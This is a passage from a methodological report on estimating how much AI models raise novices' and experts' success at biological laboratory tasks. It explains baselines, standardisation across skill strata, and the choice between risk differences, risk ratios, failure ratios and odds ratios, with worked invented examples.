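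An assessor can still put bounds on the risk difference. Suppose other evidence shows that 18% of trained people succeed without the model. If the model never lowers anyone's chance of success, it raises the trained group's success rate by between 0 and 82 points. Combined with the novices' gain of 10 points, this puts the risk difference for all users between 9 and 17 points. For attempters who get past the safeguards, it is between 4 and 53 points, which is too wide a range to guide most decisions.

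How much this gap matters depends on whose uplift is more dangerous. Some biosecurity writers say trials should concentrate on experts. Experts know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer, so they should benefit from a new capability before novices do. By the time a trial detects uplift among novices, experts may have had it for years. Past attackers also had training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons, had members with graduate degrees, and the suspect in the 2001 US anthrax attacks was an anthrax researcher.

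The main reason to study novices is that there are so many of them. Righetti considers a future AI that raises laboratory success from 20% to 40% among PhDs, from 1% to 11% among science graduates, and from 0.1% to 1% among everyone else. If attempt rates stay the same, about nine tenths of the extra successes would come from people without a PhD. A gain of 1.5 points among science graduates would produce as many extra successes as the 20-point gain among PhDs.

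The argument that novices pose more risk because there are more of them is persuasive if they gain anything at all, but existing trials are far too small to detect a gain of 1.5 percentage points. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2.5% with the usual 80% power would take roughly 1,200 people in each arm. A null result among novices therefore does not rule out a gain large enough to make them the larger source of risk. A trial of experts would probably show an effect sooner and with fewer participants.

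Trials have favoured novices so far for practical reasons. In an essay on lessons from the laboratory trial, the evaluation nonprofit METR points out that teams of experts are harder to recruit and that success is harder to define for novel research than for an established protocol. It recommends piloting designs for expert trials now. Active Site also says its method could be extended to other skill levels, such as PhD students.

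### How well anyone knows the baseline

Even for novices, the baseline surprised almost everyone. Hong and colleagues planned their trial assuming that 18.8% of the control arm would complete the three core tasks. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to forecast the result. The differences and ratios below come from the planned rates, the median forecasts and the trial result.

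| Source | Without models | With models | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.3 |
| Trial plan | 18.8% | 40.4% | 21.6 | 2.1 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 | 2.0 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.79 |

The trial's planners, the forecasters as a whole and the superforecasters all expected the models to roughly double the success rate, but their baseline estimates ranged from 8% to almost 19%. People can therefore agree on a ratio while disagreeing widely about how many people will succeed. The virologists, who knew the work best, gave the baseline estimate furthest from the observed rate, but there were only 17 of them and their difference from the other forecasters was not statistically significant.

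The observed rate is also uncertain. Five successes among 76 people are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 14%, so the median forecast of 12% may not have been far wrong. Cell culture was much easier for the control arm than the researchers had expected, so the errors ran in both directions.

METR credits the trial with establishing a baseline for novices, which had been a major point of disagreement. A control arm is the best available source because it records what people actually did, but it measures success only under the trial's conditions. Participants had free equipment and materials, and nobody was trying to catch them, which made the tasks easier than they would be outside the trial. They also could not ask for help online or study at home, and they had only 156 hours, which made the tasks harder. Across the two arms, 25 people left early or missed too many sessions, and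 the researchers counted them as failures. It isn't clear whether the conditions that made the tasks easier had more effect than those that made them harder.

Expert estimates are useful mainly because they can cover strata that no trial has reached, but they vary widely. One group of 12 experts cited by Righetti put the chance that a highly skilled person could make a virus at 55–75%, while a larger forecasting survey implied about 11% for biology PhDs. Righetti settled on 20%. Anyone who needs a baseline for trained people should show results for both ends of this range.

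Incident records cover real attackers, which trials and surveys cannot. According to Righetti, one database lists 48 attempts by individuals to obtain a biological weapon, 10 of them successful (21%). The true success rate is probably lower, because failed attempts often go unnoticed. For the same reason, the records understate how many people try. Publicly known incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States suggest about 0.3 attempts a year, but some specialists told Righetti that the true figure exceeds 10. These records are more useful for describing who attempts an attack than for estimating how often they succeed.

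Usage studies have a similar limit. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, describes a *Wall Street Journal* investigation of queries made in the summer of 2025. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of them concerned poisons. Such counts could help a developer estimate how many attempters a system has and how much training they seem to have. But some of the people asking will have been just curious, others will have escaped detection, and a log can't show whether anyone succeeded or how they would have done without the model.

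### What happens when the baseline is wrong

A study of lung-cancer screening shows how far off a baseline can be even after careful adjustment. In *Transportability methods for failure-time outcomes under assumptions for relative effect measures*, Robertson, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a large trial comparing CT scans with chest X-rays in heavy smokers to estimate how CT screening would affect deaths from any cause among similar people across the United States. A national health survey linked to death records gave them 951 people who met most of the trial's entry rules. Restricting the survey to these people helped ensure overlap with the trial population but left everyone else out.

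They first carried over the trial's risks, adjusting for differences in age, smoking history, illness and other characteristics. They then tried taking the baseline risk from the survey and applying the trial's risk ratios to it.

| Six-year risk of death | Without CT screening | With CT screening | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial participants | 6.8% | 6.3% | −0.53 | 0.92 |
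| Trial risks adjusted to the national population | 8.7% | 8.0% | −0.62 | 0.92 |
| National baseline with the trial's ratios | 15.0% | 13.7% | −1.23 | 0.92 |

Adjusting for the recorded characteristics closed less than a quarter of the gap between the trial's baseline risk and the national one, so the trial's volunteers were evidently healthier in ways those characteristics did not measure. Using the national baseline doubled the estimated benefit in percentage points, while the risk ratio stayed at 0.92.

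That stability is weaker evidence for ratios than it looks. The researchers calculated the final row from the trial's ratios, so its ratio could hardly have been very different. Nobody in the survey had access to CT screening, so the researchers could check the baseline risk but not the effect of screening. They also chose the risk ratio partly because screening prevents deaths. By Sheps's reasoning, the corresponding choice for AI uplift would be the failure ratio.

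People who volunteer for a paid laboratory study probably differ from would-be attackers in motivation and persistence, and sorting both groups by education won't remove the difference. Measuring the baseline in a group closer to the target population is worth the effort even when a full trial isn't feasible. Researchers can give trained people the task and internet access, with no AI arm, much as the Scale AI and SecureBio study did when it tested experts without models.

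Estimating the baseline risk without AI gets harder as AI use spreads. Robertson and colleagues could observe people without CT screening because it was not yet readily available. Once most people with a technical task use a model, those who don't will be an unusual group, and their success rate won't be a reliable estimate of how often everyone else would succeed without AI.

### From risks to numbers of successes

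A risk is a probability for one person, but the harm depends on how many people succeed. If N people attempt the task with or without the model, the expected number of extra successes is:

N × p1 − N × p0 = N × (p1 − p0)

The number of successes the model adds is the number of attempts times the risk difference. An attempt is one person's whole effort under the trial's conditions, however many tries that includes. In the invented system, 150 people attempt the task and the risk difference among them is 18 points, so the model adds 27 successes if it has no safeguards. With safeguards, 75 people get help and the risk difference among them is 22 points, so the model adds between 16 and 17. Calculating these counts from a risk ratio also requires a baseline risk.

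The formula assumes that the same number of people try either way. If the model also attracts new attempters, raising the number from N0 to N1, the extra successes become:

N0 × (p1 − p0) + (N1 − N0) × p1

Suppose attempts in the unsafeguarded system double from 150 to 300 with the same mix of people. The added attempts come from people who would not otherwise have tried, so all of their successes count as extra. At an assisted risk of 26.4%, the number of extra successes rises from 27 to about 67, while the risk difference stays at 18 points and the risk ratio at 3.1.

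In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) distinguish a higher chance of success ("efficacy uplift") from a larger number of attacks ("volume uplift"). Their nine models of cyberattacks multiply the number of attackers, the attacks each one launches per year, the probability of success and the damage per successful attack. No single factor accounted for most of the increase in risk. The experts who gave estimates for one of the models disagreed far more about the numbers of attackers and attacks than about the probabilities of success.

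AI will probably affect the number of attempts. Righetti suggests that someone facing a year of work and a 1% chance of success is less likely to start than someone facing three months and a 20% chance. In one scenario, he assumes that attempt rates double among people without a PhD, which alone nearly doubles the expected number of laboratory successes with AI. An uplift trial can't test this assumption, because the researchers assign the task to every participant. The evidence would have to come from incident and usage records, where a rise in attempts is hard to distinguish from better detection.

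## Standardising the trial result, step by step

An uplift trial rarely has the same mix of people as the deployment population. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* says that a truly representative sample is probably impossible for laboratory studies. It expects most researchers to recruit college students, who tend to be motivated and already familiar with AI systems. Standardisation corrects only for the differences that the strata capture. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks researchers to state the population, task, setting and AI system to which they expect a finding to apply. Reweighting the participants helps with differences in population, but not with differences in task, setting or AI system.

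### The calculation

1. For each stratum, work out the success rate without the model (p0) and with it (p1).
2. Multiply each stratum's p0 by its share of the deployment population and add up the results. The total is the population's baseline risk.
3. Do the same with p1 to get the population's assisted risk.
4. Subtract one population risk from the other, or divide them.

Take an invented trial with 1,000 people in each arm.

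| | Succeeded without the model | Succeeded with it | Difference | Ratio | Share of trial | Share of deployment population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 5 of 500 (1%) | 20 of 500 (4%) | 3 points | 4.0 | 50% | 95% |
| Trained users | 80 of 400 (20%) | 128 of 400 (32%) | 12 points | 1.6 | 40% | 4.5% |
| Specialists | 60 of 100 (60%) | 68 of 100 (68%) | 8 points | 1.13 | 10% | 0.5% |

In the trial as a whole, 14.5% of people succeeded without the model and 21.6% with it, a difference of 7.1 percentage points and a ratio of 1.49.

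Of every 10,000 members of the deployment population, 9,500 are novices, 450 are trained users and 50 are specialists. At the trial's success rates, 95 + 90 + 30 = 215 of them would succeed without the model and 380 + 144 + 34 = 558 with it. The baseline risk is 2.15% and the assisted risk 5.58%, so the difference is 3.4 points and the ratio is 2.60. Standardisation has cut the difference by more than half and raised the ratio by almost three quarters, although the success rates within each stratum are the same.

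The procedure averages the two risks separately before comparing them because this works for every measure, as Huitfeldt, Stensrud and Suzuki (2019) point out in *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework*. It also works when a group has no successes in one arm. If none of the 500 novices had succeeded without the model, their risk ratio would be undefined, but the calculation would still count the 20 who succeeded with it.

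Standardisation can make a result depend on very few people. Novices now have 95% of the weight, and their baseline is based on five successes. Two more baseline successes would have lowered the standardised ratio from 2.60 to 2.21 and the difference from 3.4 points to about 3. The 95% interval for the standardised ratio is roughly 1.6 to 4.2, compared with about 1.3 to 1.8 for the trial's own ratio. An assessor who knows the deployment shares before the trial starts should take them into account when recruiting.

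Trials restricted to novices leave whole rows of this table blank. Nobody in the trial by Hong and colleagues, for example, reported a doctorate or a professional degree. If the invented trial had also covered only novices, other evidence would have to supply the missing baselines. Even with those baselines, and assuming that the model never makes anyone less likely to succeed, the difference for the deployment population could be anything from 2.85 to 6.65 points. Nearly all of that range comes from the unknown effect on trained users. Leaving out only the specialists' row would give a range of 3.4 to 3.6 points, because specialists are so rare in this population.

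### How each measure weights the strata

Let w be a stratum's share of the deployment population, and let P0 and P1 be the population's baseline and assisted risks. Adding up over the strata:

P0 = sum of w × p0

P1 = sum of w × p1

Subtracting the first line from the second, stratum by stratum, gives the standardised difference:

P1 − P0 = sum of w × (p1 − p0)

The standardised risk difference is the average of the stratum differences, weighted by population share. In the example it is 0.95 × 3 + 0.045 × 12 + 0.005 × 8 = 3.43 points.

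For the ratio, replace each p1 with p0 × (p1 / p0), which is the same number, and divide by P0:

P1 / P0 = sum of (w × p0 / P0) × (p1 / p0)

The weight on each stratum's ratio is now w × p0 / P0, the stratum's share of baseline successes (people who would succeed without the model). Of the 215 baseline successes per 10,000 people, novices account for 44%, trained users for 42% and specialists for 14%. Weighting the ratios of 4.0, 1.6 and 1.13 by these shares gives an overall ratio of 2.60.

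The same formula explains why the trial's ratio was only 1.49. Novices were half the participants but had only 5 of the 145 baseline successes, so their fourfold ratio had a weight of 3%. The trial's ratio therefore comes almost entirely from trained users and specialists.

The epidemiologist O. S. Miettinen gave these weights in 1972 without a proof. Huitfeldt and colleagues prove the result and also give the weights for the failure ratio, which are each stratum's share of baseline failures. When success is rare, almost everybody fails without help, so the failure-ratio weights are close to the population shares. In the example, novices make up 95% of people and 96% of baseline failures.

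| Measure | Trial | Deployment population | Weight on each stratum's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | 7.1 points | 3.4 points | Share of people |
| Risk ratio | 1.49 | 2.60 | Share of baseline successes |
| Failure ratio | 0.917 | 0.965 | Share of baseline failures |
| Odds ratio | 1.62 | 2.69 | No general weights exist |

### Collapsibility, and why the odds ratio lacks it

Colnet and colleagues' definition of collapsibility makes the last column precise. A measure is collapsible if, for every population and every division into strata, its population value is a weighted average of the stratum values. The weights must be positive and add to one, and they may depend only on the strata's shares and baseline risks. If they could also depend on the assisted risks, every measure would qualify. A measure is directly collapsible if the weights are simply the shares. The risk difference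 is directly collapsible, while the risk ratio and failure ratio are collapsible with the weights above.

Medicine often restates the risk difference as the number needed to treat, which is 1 divided by the risk difference. Unlike the risk difference, this number cannot be averaged across groups by population share. In an uplift trial, it is the number of people who must get access to the model for one extra success. It is 33 for novices, 8 for trained users and 12.5 for specialists. Weighting these figures by population share gives 32, but the correct figure for the deployment population is 29. To get the correct figure, the risk difference has to be standardised first and then inverted.

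The odds ratio has a more serious problem: the overall value need not be a weighted average of the stratum values. This isn't visible in the table, where 2.69 falls between the novices' odds ratio of 4.1 and the specialists' 1.4. But suppose another model multiplies the odds of success by exactly 4 in every stratum, raising novices from 1% to 3.9%, trained users from 20% to 50%, and specialists from 60% to 86%. The overall odds ratio is then 2.6 with the trial's shares and 3.1 with the deployment shares, although any weighted average of 4, 4 and 4 is 4. Huitfeldt and colleagues prove the point in the same way with an imaginary drug whose odds ratio is 3 for men and 3 for women but 2.83 for both together.

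*Rothman diagrams* (Kenah, 2025) explains this geometrically. Each stratum is a point, with its baseline risk on the horizontal axis and its assisted risk on the vertical axis. Standardising averages the points, so a population made up of two strata lies on the straight line between them. The points with a risk ratio of 4 form a straight line, as do the points with a risk difference of 3 percentage points. If both strata are on such a line, so is every mixture of them. But the points with an odds ratio of 4 form a curve, and a mixture of strata at two different points on it lies between the curve and the diagonal, where the model has no effect.

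The size of this distortion depends on how far apart the strata are and how far the odds ratio is from 1. Kenah illustrates it with a 20-year study of smoking and death among women in Newcastle, England. A statistical model that assumes the same odds ratio for younger and older women estimates it at 1.54, but the odds ratio for a population split about evenly between the two groups would be 1.23. Uplift trials that mix novices with specialists will often have strata at least that far apart.

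An overall odds ratio can therefore differ between two populations even if the model multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. *Transportability of model-based estimands in evidence synthesis* (Remiro-Azócar, 2022) shows that a different mix of people with high and low baseline risks is enough to cause this. If the risk ratio or risk difference is the same for everyone, its overall value is the same in both populations.

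### Three shortcuts that give the wrong answer

People who have only a trial's overall result, or who combine its strata carelessly, can reach very different forecasts for the same deployment population.

| Method | Predicted gain | Extra successes per 10,000 people | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardise both risks | 3.4 points | 343 | 2.60 |
| Carry over the trial's difference | 7.1 points | 710 | 4.30 |
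| Apply the trial's ratio to the deployment baseline | 1.1 points | 105 | 1.49 |
| Average the stratum ratios by headcount, then apply the result to the deployment baseline | 6.2 points | 619 | 3.88 |

Applying the trial's risk difference unchanged to the deployment population doubles the forecast, because trained users gained the most percentage points and their share of the trial was about nine times their share of the deployment population.

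Applying the trial's ratio to a local baseline still underestimates the gain by a factor of three, even though the analyst has found out how often the actual users succeed. This is because the ratio of 1.49 comes almost entirely from people who are rare among those users. Health economists do something very similar when they apply the overall effect from an international trial to a baseline from a national registry. Jansen, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Does your cost-effectiveness model answer the question of interest?*, warn that the combination may have limited validity even if each number is sound for the population it came from.

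The headcount average is the easiest of these errors to avoid, because an analyst who has the stratum ratios usually has the stratum risks too. The headcount average gives the novices' ratio of 4.0 a weight of 95%, although novices account for only 44% of baseline successes.

In this example, the carried-over difference is too high and the carried-over ratio is too low, but an assessor can't rely on them as upper and lower limits in general. If novices had gained more percentage points than anyone else, both forecasts would have been too low.

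Averaging too early can also introduce error after standardisation, when the result goes into a larger risk model. Suppose such a model gives everyone ten independent tries at the task. If every try has the average baseline success rate of 2.15%, 19.5% of people succeed at least once without AI. Calculating the chance of at least one success separately for each stratum and then averaging gives 13.6%. The first calculation treats all 10,000 people as identical, but most of the successes come from a small group who would succeed early on. Jansen and colleagues recommend carrying individual characteristics through the whole model and averaging only the final output.

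### Carrying over the risks or carrying over the effect

The calculation so far assumes that novices in the deployment population succeed as often as novices in the trial, both with and without the model. Colnet and colleagues call this generalising the conditional outcomes. The alternative, generalising the effect, assumes only that the effect within each stratum is the same on some chosen scale, and takes the baseline risks from the deployment population. This assumption is weaker, because it follows from the first and also allows the baseline risks to differ, but it requires the analyst to choose a scale.

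Suppose a separate study finds that 0.6% of novices in the deployment population succeed without the model, compared with 1% in the trial. The rates in the other two strata match those in the trial.

| What carries over from the trial | Novices without and with the model | Gain for the population | Ratio for the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both risks | 1.0% and 4.0% | 3.4 points | 2.60 |
| Stratum differences | 0.6% and 3.6% | 3.4 points | 2.94 |
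| Stratum failure ratios | 0.6% and 3.6% | 3.4 points | 2.94 |
| Stratum risk ratios | 0.6% and 2.4% | 2.3 points | 2.29 |

The new baseline rules out the first row, since the two groups of novices clearly don't have the same risks. The other three rows all fit both the trial and the new study, and yet they disagree about the gain by a third. (The failure ratio and the difference agree here only because success is so rare among novices.)

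An analyst can't settle this by assuming that both the differences and the ratios carry over. Dahabreh, Robertson and Steingrimsson (2022), in *Learning about treatment effects in a new target population*, show that the two assumptions are largely incompatible. If a stratum's ratio is r in both populations, its difference is p0 × (r − 1) in each. Those differences can be equal only if r is 1, meaning the model has no effect on average, or if p0 is the same in both populations, in which case both risks carry over.

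Assessors can therefore check whether the trial's control arm and the deployment population have the same baseline in each stratum. If they do, the choice of scale doesn't matter. Otherwise, the assessor needs a reason for preferring one scale. Dahabreh and colleagues note that epidemiologists tend to trust ratios more than differences, but see no logical basis for that as a general rule and recommend judging each case separately. For uplift, Sheps's reasoning favours the failure ratio.

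Carrying over stratum risk ratios also has a practical weakness. Wang, Levis and colleagues (2024) develop statistical methods for this approach in *Causal inference under transportability assumptions for conditional relative effect measures*. They find that the results depend heavily on how well the analyst has estimated the trial's control-arm risks, which are the denominators of the ratios. In the invented trial, the denominator for 95% of the population is estimated from five successes out of 500.

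Every row after the first also requires a baseline measured in people who don't have the model. If some of the deployment population already use it, Dahabreh and colleagues' formulas require the further assumption that, within each stratum (or after adjusting for further characteristics), people without the model are comparable to people with it. Measuring the baseline before release avoids this assumption.

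### Which characteristics need adjustment

A prognostic factor predicts success without the model. An effect modifier is a characteristic across which the model's effect varies on a stated scale. Training is both in the invented trial, because the baseline differs between strata and so does the effect, whichever scale is used. Other characteristics might predict success without changing how many percentage points the model adds, and an analyst who could ignore them would have much less to measure.

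Colnet and colleagues' main result is that carrying over the risk difference sometimes requires adjusting for fewer characteristics than carrying over the risks. To carry over the risks, an analyst must adjust for every characteristic that is distributed differently in the two populations and affects either the baseline or the effect. For the risk difference, it is enough to adjust for those that modify the difference. Other measures generally require adjusting for all of them.

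The overall difference weights each stratum only by its share, so if the stratum differences stay at 3, 12 and 8 points, the overall difference stays at 3.43 points whatever the baseline risks are. The weights for the overall ratio also depend on the baseline risks. If the stratum ratios stay the same but the trained users' baseline falls from 20% to 10%, the overall ratio rises from 2.60 to 2.86. Colnet and colleagues prove that the risk difference and its rescaled versions are the only collapsible measures that can separate the effect from the baseline in this way, both within strata and in the population as a whole.

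In one simulation, six characteristics predicted a numerical outcome. Three of them also modified the effect of treatment, and four were distributed differently in the trial and the target population. Carrying over the risk difference required adjusting for only the two characteristics that both modified the effect and differed between the populations. Carrying over the other measures required adjusting for all four that differed.

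The result assumes that the trial is sound and includes people from every stratum of the deployment population. It also assumes that, within groups defined by the measured effect modifiers, the risk difference is the same in the trial and in deployment. Finally, the mathematical set-up treats the characteristics that differ between the populations as independent of those that don't, which is a strong assumption for traits like education, money and skill with AI.

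The bigger limitation for uplift is that people either complete the task or don't. A probability can't go above 100%, so someone who already succeeds 95% of the time can't gain 12 points. With a yes/no outcome, the difference often depends on the baseline, as it would if the model helped a fixed share of the people who would otherwise fail. Anything that predicts the baseline then modifies the difference, so the longer list of characteristics is needed again. Colnet and colleagues acknowledge this. In their simulation with a yes/no outcome, where the effect was built to depend on the baseline in this way, carrying over the difference required adjusting for every prognostic factor that differed between the populations.

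Persistence, which nobody has measured, illustrates both possibilities. Suppose half the novices in the trial are persistent and succeed 1.8% of the time without the model, while the rest succeed 0.2% of the time. These rates average to the 1% in the table. Suppose also that only a quarter of the novices in deployment are persistent, which gives their baseline of 0.6%.

| How the model helps novices | Persistent novices | Other novices | Trial average | Deployment average |
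|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 3 points for everyone | 1.8% to 4.8% | 0.2% to 3.2% | 1% to 4% | 0.6% to 3.6% |
| Multiplies everyone's chance by 4 | 1.8% to 7.2% | 0.2% to 0.8% | 1% to 4% | 0.6% to 2.4% |

If the model adds 3 percentage points to everyone's chance of success, persistence is a prognostic factor but does not modify the risk difference. An analyst who standardises by training alone then gets the right difference, 3.4 points, but the wrong ratio, 2.60 instead of 2.94. If the model multiplies everyone's chance by 4, persistence does modify the difference, and the same analysis gives 3.4 points when the correct figure is 2.3. The trial's novice row is identical in both cases. The researchers would have needed to record persistence to tell them apart, and even then the trial might have been too small.

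If the model has any effect, a characteristic that predicts success must modify that effect on at least one scale. Jansen and colleagues point out that if such a characteristic doesn't change the risk difference, it must change the risk ratio. Kenah regards modification as normal, since it would be an astonishing coincidence for several strata to have exactly the same value of any one measure. Analysts who leave out a strong predictor of success because they assume it doesn't modify the risk difference are therefore taking a risk, usually for little gain.

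Jansen and colleagues also question how much the choice of measure can help. Their decision models need the chance of an event under each treatment, and those chances depend on the same characteristics whichever measure the analyst uses. The measure only changes how that dependence is split between the baseline and the effect. The same applies to uplift when an assessor wants the assisted risk as well as the gain. An assessor who needs only the gain can still benefit from Colnet and colleagues' result if there is good reason to think the model adds about the same number of percentage points at different baselines.

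Measuring the right characteristics may not be enough if the deployment data give only a separate total for each one. Remiro-Azócar shows that when the effect varies, overall risk ratios and odds ratios generally depend on the joint distribution of effect modifiers and prognostic factors. An assessor who knows that 5% of the population has training and 25% is persistent still can't tell how many trained people are persistent. An assessor commissioning a user survey should therefore ask for a cross-tabulation, which would give that number.

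### One method for several measures

With Colnet and colleagues' method, analysts can carry over stratum effects only for collapsible measures, which excludes the odds ratio. *A Unified Framework for the Transportability of Population-Level Causal Measures* (Boughdiri, Berenfeld and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) removes that restriction for analysts who know the baseline risks in the target population. Its method covers more than a dozen measures, including all four used here, because each can be calculated from the two average risks.

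The method converts every stratum effect back into an assisted risk before averaging anything:

| Effect that carries over | Assisted risk in the stratum |
|---|---|
| Risk difference (RD) | p0 + RD |
| Risk ratio (RR) | RR × p0 |
| Failure ratio (FR) | 1 − FR × (1 − p0) |
| Odds ratio (OR) | OR × p0 / (1 − p0 + OR × p0) |

In each formula, p0 is the baseline risk in the deployment population. The analyst averages the assisted risks and the baseline risks separately, weighting each by population share, and then calculates the required measures from the two averages. Suppose the stratum odds ratios of 4.1, 1.9 and 1.4 carry over, and novices have the lower baseline of 0.6%. The assisted risks are then 2.4%, 32% and 68%, the population's odds ratio is 2.37, and its risk difference is 2.3 percentage points. The analyst never averages the odds ratios, so it doesn't matter that they aren't collapsible.

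With three strata and a success rate for each, this is simple arithmetic. It is harder if the assessor also adjusts for persistence, money and skill with AI, because many combinations of these traits will contain few or no participants. Analysts then need a statistical model. One kind weights each participant by how much more common similar people are in the target population than in the trial. Another predicts each person's chance of success from their characteristics. Boughdiri and colleagues recommend a "doubly robust" estimator, which combines the two and gives the right answer in large samples if either model is correct. In a simulation where the prediction model had the wrong form, estimates based on prediction alone were far from the true values for every measure, while the recommended estimator's were close to them.

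A second simulation separated carrying over risks from carrying over effects by giving both populations the same stratum effects but different baselines. Methods that assume equal risks still got the risk difference right, because the baseline error cancels when one risk is subtracted from the other, but they got the risk ratio and odds ratio wrong. The first two rows of the table with the lower novice baseline show the same pattern, with equal gains and different ratios.

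Each of these simulations used 50,000 people, about 30% of them in the trial, so they provide little evidence of how the methods perform in a typical uplift trial, which has one or two hundred participants. Boughdiri and colleagues also applied their methods to real data on tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, in patients with brain injuries. They combined a trial of more than 9,000 patients from 29 countries with records of more than 8,000 patients in French trauma centres, adjusting for six characteristics such as age and blood pressure. They used only the methods that carry over risks, because estimating how an effect varies between patients is difficult with real data. The trial had suggested a benefit, but the analysis suggested that the drug would have little or no effect on deaths among the French patients. An uplift trial with 150 participants can probably support two or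 three broad strata, and an assessor should choose them before seeing the results.

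## Carrying a single published figure to a different baseline

Standardisation needs a success rate for every stratum, but many publications give only one overall result. To forecast the effect in the deployment population from that result, an assessor must assume that some measure of the effect, such as the risk difference or the risk ratio, is the same there as in the trial. Knowing how the model helps people can sometimes show which assumption is right.

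### One trial, four forecasts

Suppose 20% of a trial's participants succeeded without the model and 30% succeeded with it. The risk difference is 10 percentage points, the risk ratio is 1.5, the odds ratio is 1.71 and the failure ratio is 0.875. Each column of the table below shows the assisted risk at other baselines if one of these figures stays constant.

| Baseline risk | Constant difference | Constant risk ratio | Constant odds ratio | Constant failure ratio |
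|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 1.5% | 1.7% | 13.4% |
| 5% | 15% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 16.9% |
| 20% (the trial) | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 50% | 60% | 75% | 63.2% | 56.3% |
| 80% | 90% | 120% | 87.3% | 82.5% |

In the top row, 99% of people would fail alone. With the model, 87.5% of them still fail, which is 86.6% of the population. The other 13.4% of the population succeeds.

Among 10,000 people with a baseline of 1%, a constant risk ratio implies 50 extra successes and a constant failure ratio implies about 1,240, though both assumptions match the trial's results exactly. At baselines below the trial's, the failure ratio gives the highest forecast of the four measures and the risk ratio gives the lowest. At baselines above the trial's, the risk ratio gives the highest and the failure ratio the lowest, so neither is always the cautious choice.

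A risk ratio of 1.5 can't hold for people whose baseline is above two thirds, because it would forecast a success rate above 100%, like the 120% in the bottom row. A risk difference of 10 points fails in the same way above a baseline of 90%. When the model raises the success rate, the odds ratio and the failure ratio always forecast a rate between 0% and 100%, but the forecast can still be badly wrong.

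A constant risk ratio or odds ratio also predicts that people with no chance of succeeding alone will have no chance with the model, however good the model is. Huitfeldt, Goldstein and Swanson (2018), in *The choice of effect measure for binary outcomes*, count this among the shortcomings of both measures. The failure ratio in the example would instead give these people a 12.5% chance of succeeding with the model.

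The forecasts diverge just as much with real scores. Carrying the novices' result on the Virology Capabilities Test over to the experts gives 45% with the risk difference, 41% with the failure ratio, 67% with the odds ratio, and an impossible 121% with the risk ratio. Nobody knows which of the first three is closest.

Jansen and colleagues stress that the published figure must also be compatible with the baseline it is applied to. This is easy to get wrong with an odds ratio from a regression. Such an odds ratio often describes people who are alike in training and other respects, in which case it shouldn't be applied to the average baseline of a mixed population. In the earlier example of a model that multiplies everyone's odds by 4, the deployment population had a baseline of 2.15%. Applying the 4 directly to that baseline gives an assisted risk of 8.1%, but applying it within each stratum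 and taking the weighted average gives 6.4%.

### Two measures cannot both stay constant

An assessor can't assume that the risk difference and the risk ratio both carry over to a new baseline. The difference equals p0 × (risk ratio − 1), where p0 is the baseline risk, so changing p0 changes at least one of the two measures unless the model has no effect.

Similar algebra shows that almost no other pair of measures can agree at more than one baseline. The exception is the risk difference and the odds ratio, which can agree at exactly two. A rise from 20% to 30% and a rise from 70% to 80% are both 10 points, and both have an odds ratio of 1.71. At any third baseline, the two measures give different forecasts.

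An analyst who has only a single published figure must assume more than one who has results for each stratum. Dahabreh and colleagues point out that analysts who apply a trial's overall ratio to a new baseline assume that the ratio carries over and does not vary with training or anything else. They call this a strong assumption, though it is common in economic models.

The assessor still needs a baseline for the deployment population. When there are no outcome data from that population, a statistical model built on data from elsewhere can predict the baseline. Dahabreh and colleagues consider this less than ideal because it adds the assumption that the model fits the deployment population.

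After a release, the shortage may be of people without the model. Shook-Sa, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting summary measures of relative effects from randomised trials*, deal with the equivalent problem in breast cancer. They had records of women in England who received hormone treatment, and a summary of its relative effect from trials, but no trustworthy comparison group of untreated women. If the available summary is a risk ratio, their formula works backwards from the risk among treated people:

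gain = p1 × (1 − 1 / risk ratio)

Suppose researchers test a system's existing users and find an assisted risk of 15%. A constant risk ratio of 1.5 then implies a baseline of 10% and a gain of 5 points, while a constant failure ratio of 0.875 implies a baseline of 2.9% and a gain of 12 points.

Such a test can also rule out an assumption. With a failure ratio of 0.875, even people who could never succeed without the model would succeed 12.5% of the time with it, so an assisted risk of 8% would show that the failure ratio had changed. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* describes a similar check for the risk ratio, which some baselines can rule out. If 70% of the deployment population succeeds without the model, a risk ratio of 1.5 is impossible because it would imply an assisted risk of 105%. Most real baselines and assisted risks will pass both checks, so the assessor still needs a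 reason to prefer one measure.

### Three ways a model can help

That reason can't come from mathematics alone. Colnet and colleagues show that for each of these measures there is a pattern of outcomes in which that measure alone captures the effect. The choice of measure therefore depends on which pattern resembles the way people use the model. Three simple cases give very different answers.

**A required step.** Suppose a task requires both know-how and access to equipment. The model raises everyone's chance of having the know-how from 0.2 to 0.5 and does nothing about equipment. If one group has a 0.9 chance of access, its success rate rises from 18% to 45%. If another has a 0.05 chance, its rate rises from 1% to 2.5%. The risk ratio is 2.5 in both groups, because access multiplies the baseline and the assisted risk alike and cancels out. Writing k0 and k1 for the chance of know-how without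 and with the model, and a for access:

difference = (k1 × a) − (k0 × a) = (k1 / k0 − 1) × p0

With these numbers the difference is 1.5 times the baseline, so it grows in proportion to the baseline.

The result depends on people differing only in their access to equipment. If trained people already have a 0.8 chance of know-how and the model raises it to 0.9, their risk ratio is 1.125, whatever equipment they have. A risk ratio might therefore carry over well between richer and poorer novices but badly between novices and specialists.

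**A second route.** Now suppose the model offers a separate way to complete the task that works 10% of the time, regardless of whether the person could have succeeded alone. An AI agent that does all the work itself would come close to this. People with a baseline of 1% reach 10.9%, and people with a baseline of 60% reach 64%. The failure ratio is 0.9 in both groups, because one in ten would-be failures turns into a success. If the route works with probability s:

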